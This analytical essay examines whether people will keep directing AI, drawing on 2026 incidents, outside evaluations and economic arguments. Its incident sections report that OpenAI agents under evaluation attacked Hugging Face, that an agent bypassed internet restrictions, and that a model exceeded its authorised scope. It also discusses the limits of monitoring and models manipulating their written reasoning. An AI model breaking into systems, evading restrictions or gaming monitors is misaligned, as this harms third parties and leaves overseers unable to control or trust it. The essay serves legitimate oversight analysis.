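### What outsiders have found

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result.

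*Autonomous AI research is still far away* (Vincent, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study and says it contradicts OpenAI and Anthropic. The study's findings are mostly consistent with what both companies say, which is that agents carry out experiments well but people are still needed to choose questions and judge results. The study does undercut any suggestion that success on a well-defined problem, such as Anthropic's supervision project, shows that agents can do open-ended research. But two papers are a small sample, and the authors judged answers to their own questions, already knowing their own answers.

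The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

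METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

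The employees' own estimates were much higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff answering informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

If METR is right, people have less time to supervise each advance, even if they still make all the same decisions. A company that needed a year to make an improvement now needs about six months, so its staff have half as long to test the result before the next one arrives.

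### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack and its discovery. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cover the pauses that followed. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

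| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and shuts down a service it uses for training |
| After 20 July | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking ability |
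| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause; its largest planned reinforcement-learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts that run |

OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. OpenAI's staff could shut down the agents at any time, and did so on the day they found out. This could prevent further harm, but they had no influence on the attack because they didn't know about it while it was happening.

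OpenAI had about two days to stop the attack while it was under way, whereas an operator in Tempe had only seconds to act and was looking elsewhere, so human reaction time wasn't the problem at OpenAI. A person or monitoring system had to notice what the agents were doing. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, far more than a few people could follow by reading their work.

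Anthropic's figures show that people can do little of this monitoring themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending five seconds checking each decision would have taken roughly 8,700 people working full time. Instead, an automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

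This is deferral on a huge scale, with people seeing one flagged transcript in 2,000. It may work well if the monitors pick the right 50, but Anthropic would need to plant errors to estimate how many harmful actions get through. Anthropic's monitor at least acts before the agent does, whereas OpenAI's discovery came a week too late.

Monitoring may also become harder. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this method is becoming less dependable, partly because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

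### What a training pause stops

A pause is a decision about how to use compute, and its effect depends on how much the pause covers. When OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, its use of compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most runs with Astra-class models were tests of the new safety and security measures.

In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, OpenAI used 59.2% fewer chips on Astra-class models but 17.2% more on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about 25 of every 100 chips in the workloads OpenAI examined. The restrictions freed about 15 of those 25, about 13 went to other models, and total use fell by about 2%.

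Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that restricting one model may shift compute to other research instead of slowing AI development. This hardly matters to a company that wants to contain a dangerous model, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to give safety research time to catch up, because researchers carry on with other models and may later apply what they learn to the restricted one. A pause with that aim would have to limit total compute or reserve the freed chips for safety work. Anthropic says that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July, but adds that safety research can take a lot of people's time without using many chips.

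OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

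Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions show that people at the laboratories can still stop training and withhold a model, even at considerable cost. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. Pausing as a precaution is harder because competitors may carry on. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September, while METR was still at the company measuring how much its progress had accelerated.

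### Outside evaluators

A laboratory usually decides for itself whether its models have become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. METR disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning on this twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research and relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

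Part of the disagreement is about how much AI has sped up the work. Anthropic said in August that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's later estimate of 1.9 doesn't directly contradict this, because it compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, not with work done without AI. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

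Readers can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also protects the company's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged. A government body or a second evaluator could check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

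Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match the commitment. McCandlish said in November that METR's assessment was separate from Anthropic's plan.

The evaluators' tasks at Anthropic would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. The published description does not give them the power to stop a training run, so their influence would come from what they tell the public and regulators. They could help most with incidents that a company knows about but does not disclose. Kahn reports that a different group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and that the company failed to disclose it. An embedded evaluator might have made that public,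 but would have learned of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI did only if they were watching the agents more closely than its staff were.

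## The argument that people will keep setting goals and directing computing power

In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic still chose the research questions, allocated the compute and decided when to stop training. Several writers expect people to keep this kind of role throughout the economy, even if machines do nearly all the work. People would then be over the loop almost everywhere, setting the goals that determine what the machines work on.

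Four claims support this view. People know what they want, and machines can't replace them as the source of that knowledge. Important projects move slowly enough that consulting people delays them little. Institutions can choose to keep AI under control, and will employ many people to do it. Finally, chips and data centres belong to people, whom courts can hold liable. The claims depend on each other, since an owner who knows what she wants still loses control if her company has no time to ask her. Some economists add an argument from comparative advantage, but it is mainly about jobs.

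### Can a machine know what people want?

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues on his blog Noahpinion that people will keep setting goals. He expects future jobs to resemble that of Bill Lumbergh, the plodding manager in the film *Office Space* who pesters his engineers for reports. Lumbergh understands less than the engineers do, but his paperwork keeps their work roughly in line with what the company wants.

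Smith starts from the checking that people already do, much of it to catch plain mistakes such as invented references. As machines make fewer of these mistakes, checkers will spend more of their time on whether the output suits the person who asked for it, because a report with no errors can still answer the wrong question.

He doubts that a second AI could do this checking, because it would have biases of its own. He cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which language models that screened job applications preferred CVs they had written themselves. The researchers found ways to cut this bias by about half, but people first had to decide that they didn't want it.

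Smith's claim is strongest about where goals come from. A chief executive's goals are hers by definition, so no machine can replace her as their source. But predicting what she would choose is an ordinary skill, and a machine might become better at it than her deputy. If it predicted 99 of every 100 choices correctly and flagged the other as uncertain, it would need to ask her about only that one. Smith accepts that such a machine is conceivable, though he thinks current systems are very far from it.

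He also expects powerful AI to develop goals of its own, so he thinks people will always have to keep it on task. He compares the supervisor to a mother who looks in every half hour to check that her brilliant son is doing his homework. This gives people a reason to supervise AI, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. They need to be able to tell whether the AI is doing the task or only appears to be, and the AI has to obey them.

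Machines might also change what people want. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If the chief executive got her goals from conversations with the system that carries them out, she would sincerely approve every plan but have almost no influence, because the system would have done much the same without her.

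These results challenge a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they repeat their view that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result doesn't refute this, because many donors are glad they gave even though it left them poorer, and giving once is a much smaller step than a lasting change of goals.

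Smith's defenders can also point out that people have always formed their wants under the influence of parents, friends and advertisers, and still count those wants as their own. Someone who distrusts one AI's advice can consult a rival system or another person. That protection would be much weaker if most advice came from a few similar models.

### Is there time to ask?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that competition may remove people from decisions even if nobody wants that result. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that do. AI systems could gain influence this way without plotting for it, because people would hand it over freely.

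Timothy B. Lee replies to this passage in Understanding AI. Besides his factory example, in which a week of review barely delays the opening, he points out that many organisations could already work much faster if they dropped some checks. Banks and hospitals keep them because a serious mistake would cost more than the extra speed would earn, and because whoever approved it could face professional or legal consequences.

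Review adds proportionally more time to a project when the rest of the work is quick. If a factory takes 78 weeks to build, a one-week review adds about 1.3%. If robots and better planning cut construction to eight weeks, the same review adds 12.5%. Lee's claim is therefore most likely to hold while physical work stays slow.

Whether a company keeps its reviewers also depends on who pays for mistakes. A company that cares only about money will pay for a review if

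k × p × L > R

where R is the cost of the review, including delay, p is the chance that it prevents an error, L is the harm the error would do, and k is the share of that harm that the company bears. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and prevents a $5 million error once in every 1,000 decisions.

| Situation | Harm prevented per review | Company's share of the harm | Benefit to the company | Does it keep the review? |
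|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm | $5,000 | 100% | $5,000 | Yes |
| Most harm falls on others | $5,000 | 10% | $500 | No |
| Machine makes a tenth as many errors | $500 | 100% | $500 | No |

In the second row, the company drops a review that is worth five times its cost, and competitors that keep theirs will have higher expenses. This is the danger Bengio and colleagues describe. In the third row, the review costs more than the harm it prevents, so dropping it makes sense. A fall in human review is therefore not by itself evidence that competition has forced anyone to be reckless.

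Lee's examples, such as finance, medicine and aviation, are mostly industries where regulators and courts make companies pay for much of the harm they cause. He has less reason for confidence about industries where they don't. Liability also stops working for very large accidents. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most about 1% of it, even under the strictest law.

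Bengio and colleagues propose requiring developers of the most powerful systems to show in advance that the risks are acceptable, instead of relying on payment afterwards. Developers would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that others can test. Stricter rules would also take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability. If governments adopted these rules, a company could not gain an advantage over its domestic rivals by skipping the checks, but countries would still compete with each other.

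Lee says that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence or in a sudden jump in AI's abilities. His argument is much weaker for anyone who does. One of his readers objected that human approval protects nobody if an AI can persuade people to approve its plans, even if the review is slow and well funded.

### Control as a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend mainly on the institutions that use it. In their view, a new capability affects society only after a long series of steps in which companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change. People can intervene at each step. They also think AI can be controlled without first being given the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

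They think people will have plenty to do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the same work, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this with the industrial revolution, which also redefined most work. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The profession now expects decades of growth, although nobody has identified anything specific that radiologists do better than AI.

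The radiology example is good evidence that institutions can keep people employed long after experts have predicted their replacement, but weaker evidence that people will stay in control. A hospital can keep its radiologists and still gain little from pairing them with AI, as the chest X-ray experiment showed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI causes harm when organisations deploy it, not when developers build it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation at OpenAI, not working for a customer. One could reply that running an agent with access to tools already counts as deployment. That would keep the principle intact, but laboratories would then need strong controls long before release.

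A different objection is that overseers may lose the ability to judge what they approve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) takes Bainbridge's argument about operators who fall out of practice, extends it to current AI, and concludes that better AI could make oversight worse. It cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best model scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023 and about 94% by 2026.

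Those scores show only that the machines have improved. The colonoscopy study is more direct evidence that experts have declined, although it couldn't establish the cause. But an overseer can fall behind without losing any skill if the work becomes too difficult for her to assess. Smith quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. This is one researcher's impression, but it comes from long experience of using agents on difficult tasks.

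People often direct experts whose work they couldn't do. A patient can choose a surgeon without knowing how to operate, and an owner can reject a factory because it is in the wrong town. This works when the person can see the result soon enough for it to matter. It works badly for decisions such as whether an AI system is safe to release, where the result may come too late. In those cases the overseer needs to understand the evidence or have independent experts who do. The World Economic Forum article proposes requiring overseers to show that they can override the system.

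Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as much as a prediction, so their argument that institutions can control AI doesn't prove that institutions will do so. To show that institutions adopt technology slowly, they cite American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. The same example suggests that institutions may be slow to adopt new safeguards. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

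Narayanan and Kapoor say they are most likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds better versions of itself, which then build better ones. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. A year later Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development, though people still chose and approved the work. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a better design can't remove limits outside the machine, such as laws, construction times and the need for real-world data. That reply is reasonable for hospitals and courts, but laboratories can use a better research agent almost immediately.

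### Owners and the off switch

An AI system needs chips, electricity and a building. At least for now, people own these and have the legal right to shut them down. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) explains that this dependence on hardware gives governments an unusually practical means of control. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so officials could track where the chips go, limit how much compute a developer uses, and require security features in the hardware. He would also make developers of the most autonomous and capable systems strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence.

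Aguirre thinks AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people would absorb its owners' power, because nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict. He doesn't conclude that people will stay in charge by default, and he wants governments to use their control over compute to prevent anyone from building such AI.

His conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since people routinely restrain things they can't fully predict, including other people. But he is right that legal ownership differs from influence. An owner who approves whatever her system proposes is in the same position as a radiologist who signs every report unchanged. An off switch also does little good if using it would ruin the company, or if the owner doesn't know anything is wrong, as happened at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face.

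A court can assign liability only if it can find a responsible person. One of Lee's readers said the chain of responsibility will always end with a human unless governments give AI agents property rights, which he didn't expect to be popular. That human may still be in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

In an earlier post, Smith argued that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. The example below gives invented numbers for a drug company that can use either a machine or a person.

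| | Drug designs per hour | Patient calls per hour | Designs given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |

The machine is 100 times faster than a person at designing drugs and five times faster at answering calls. Suppose each design is worth $100, the calls must be answered, and the company can't get more compute. Each call takes the machine three minutes, in which it could have produced half a design, worth $50. A person who answers four calls in an hour frees the machine for 12 minutes, enough time for two designs. Her hour is therefore worth up to $200 to the company, even though the machine could do her job faster. If she designed drugs herself, she would produce only $10 worth an hour.

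The result depends on compute being scarce and having a better use, and on several assumptions that critics reject. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (Am I Stronger Yet?) objects that people's work may be worse as well as slower, that dealing with people takes time, and that jobs may change faster than people can retrain. The next table quantifies some of these objections by changing one assumption at a time.

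| What changes | Most that the person's hour is worth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 |
| The machine spends three minutes per call briefing her and checking her work | $0 |
| She mishandles one more call in 50 than the machine, at a cost of $5,000 each | −$200 |
| Compute becomes so plentiful that an extra design is worth only $2 | $4 |

In the second row, the machine spends as long supervising her as it would answering the call itself. In the third, her extra mistakes cost $400 an hour, twice what she saves. In the last row, she still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, but she can't live on $4 an hour. The principle guarantees that there is something she should do if she works at all, but not that it pays a decent wage.

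A reader of the rebuttal defended Smith by arguing that machines would be so valuable in research that using them for ordinary jobs would be far too expensive. This amounts to assuming that each design is worth more. At $1,000 per design, the person's hour would be worth $2,000 before mistakes, and she would be worth hiring even with the higher error rate. The defence works as long as compute stays that scarce, but a high price for compute also gives companies a strong reason to build more.

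People also need energy, land and food, and the machines' owners may want the same energy and land. If the owners bid up prices until the person needed $250 an hour to live, a job worth $200 would not support her. Smith acknowledges this but expects governments to limit AI's use of energy or tax its owners. As Am I Stronger Yet? observes, that is a prediction about politics, and economics no longer guarantees the result.

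Even if every assumption holds, the person gets a job answering the telephone. The company decided to make drugs, put a value on each design and assigned her the calls. Her job and wage would be the same if an AI system had made those decisions. Comparative advantage would put people in charge only if they gave up less by directing machines than by doing any other task, as Smith's newer argument about wants suggests. Even then, they might only be paid advisers whose employer could ignore them.

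### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages when compute can do all valuable work and keeps growing without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. In the simplest version of his model, all work is a bottleneck, and total output eventually becomes

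Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace all its workers, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. A worker earns the value of the compute she saves. Workers' total share of income is therefore

H/(Q + H)

When compute equals H, workers receive half of all income. When compute grows to 99 times H, they receive 1%. Their total wages are the same in both cases, but output is 50 times larger in the second, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of compute.

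Restrepo explains why machines would eventually do some of every kind of essential work, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that they should specialise and leave some kinds to people. Suppose machines produced energy and people made all the deliveries. Compute would keep growing, but the number of people would not, so the economy would have ever more energy and the same number of deliveries. Eventually it would be worth using some of the compute for deliveries. People could still make deliveries, but their wages could not exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them.

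Restrepo lists decision making as a possible example of bottleneck work and judicial work as one of supplementary work, though he offers both only as illustrations. If he has classified them correctly, machines would eventually take part in the decisions that growth depends on, while judges might keep their jobs because the economy could grow without more of them.

He roughly estimates the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then equal between 80,000 and 8 million times today's capacity. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match all those brains in 16 to 23 years and reach 99 times their total about seven years later. This calculation assumes that a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, and nobody knows whether that is true.

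Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute will grow so smoothly. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, they face the same physical limits. Thompson et al. also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

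They are less optimistic than Restrepo about workers. He shows that total wages would be higher than in a world with no AI, because workers could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and earn what they did before. But today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could still lose compared with now. The comparison also assumes that the zone would not have to compete with machines for land and energy.

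The model's main implication for who directs the machines is that workers would lose bargaining power. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the future he models "we would not be missed". Workers could therefore no longer get their way by threatening to strike. The owners of compute would still be people, and nothing in the model prevents them from setting its goals. Thompson and his co-authors worry that these owners' wealth could become overwhelming political power. People would then still direct compute, but those people could be only a few thousand shareholders.

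### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern beyond wages. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can fill these roles, each institution has less reason to respond to people. The losses also reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs workers might spend part of its profits lobbying for laws that suit it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies might be willing to pass them.

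This argument challenges the claims about both institutions and ownership, because it does not require an AI system to rebel or anyone to make an obviously bad decision. Every data centre could have an owner, and a legislature could approve every law, while ordinary people's wishes made less and less difference.

The argument is plausible, but it probably understates how long political rights can last without economic leverage. Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of influence in democracies because they vote. But they also have working relatives and live in states that depend on workers' taxes, so their example can't show what would happen if almost nobody's work mattered.

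People also have time to act while they still have leverage. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. When workers receive only 1% of income in his model, a 10% tax on the income from compute would raise nearly ten times as much as all wages combined. The main obstacle would be passing the tax, which would be easiest now, when it would raise relatively little, and hardest when people most needed it. A law that automatically raised the rate as workers' share of income fell would help, although a later government could repeal it.

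### Observations that would favour either side

Much of this disagreement is about the future, but parts of it can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to have large effects in particular fields. This would measure what agents can do, while the observations in the table concern whether people still make a difference.

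| Question | Would favour lasting human direction | Would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do people's goals remain their own? | People who write down their goals before months of AI advice mostly keep them, or change them for reasons they still accept later | Their goals move towards whatever researchers told the AI to promote |
| Does review survive competition? | Companies that keep useful reviews hold their market share | Companies drop reviews while the public bears the cost of their mistakes |
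| Can overseers judge what they approve? | They reject most planted bad plans, even when an AI argues for them | They catch fewer as the AI improves |
| Do owners use their control? | They stop valuable projects before an accident, and total compute use falls | They stop only after harm, or move the chips to similar work |
| Do people without compute keep a say? | Governments tax compute and protect rights as workers' share of income falls | Public services and voters' influence shrink along with that share |

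The laboratories' pauses in 2026 are early evidence of how owners use their control. This evidence mostly favours the critics, because most of the pauses followed an incident and OpenAI moved most of the chips it freed in August to other models.

The test with planted plans would be the cheapest to run. A company could give its managers a set of proposals, some with a serious flaw, and randomly assign an AI to argue for each proposal, argue against it or stay silent. If managers rejected the flawed plans only when the AI opposed them, their approval would add little protection. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether their judgement was keeping up with the AI.
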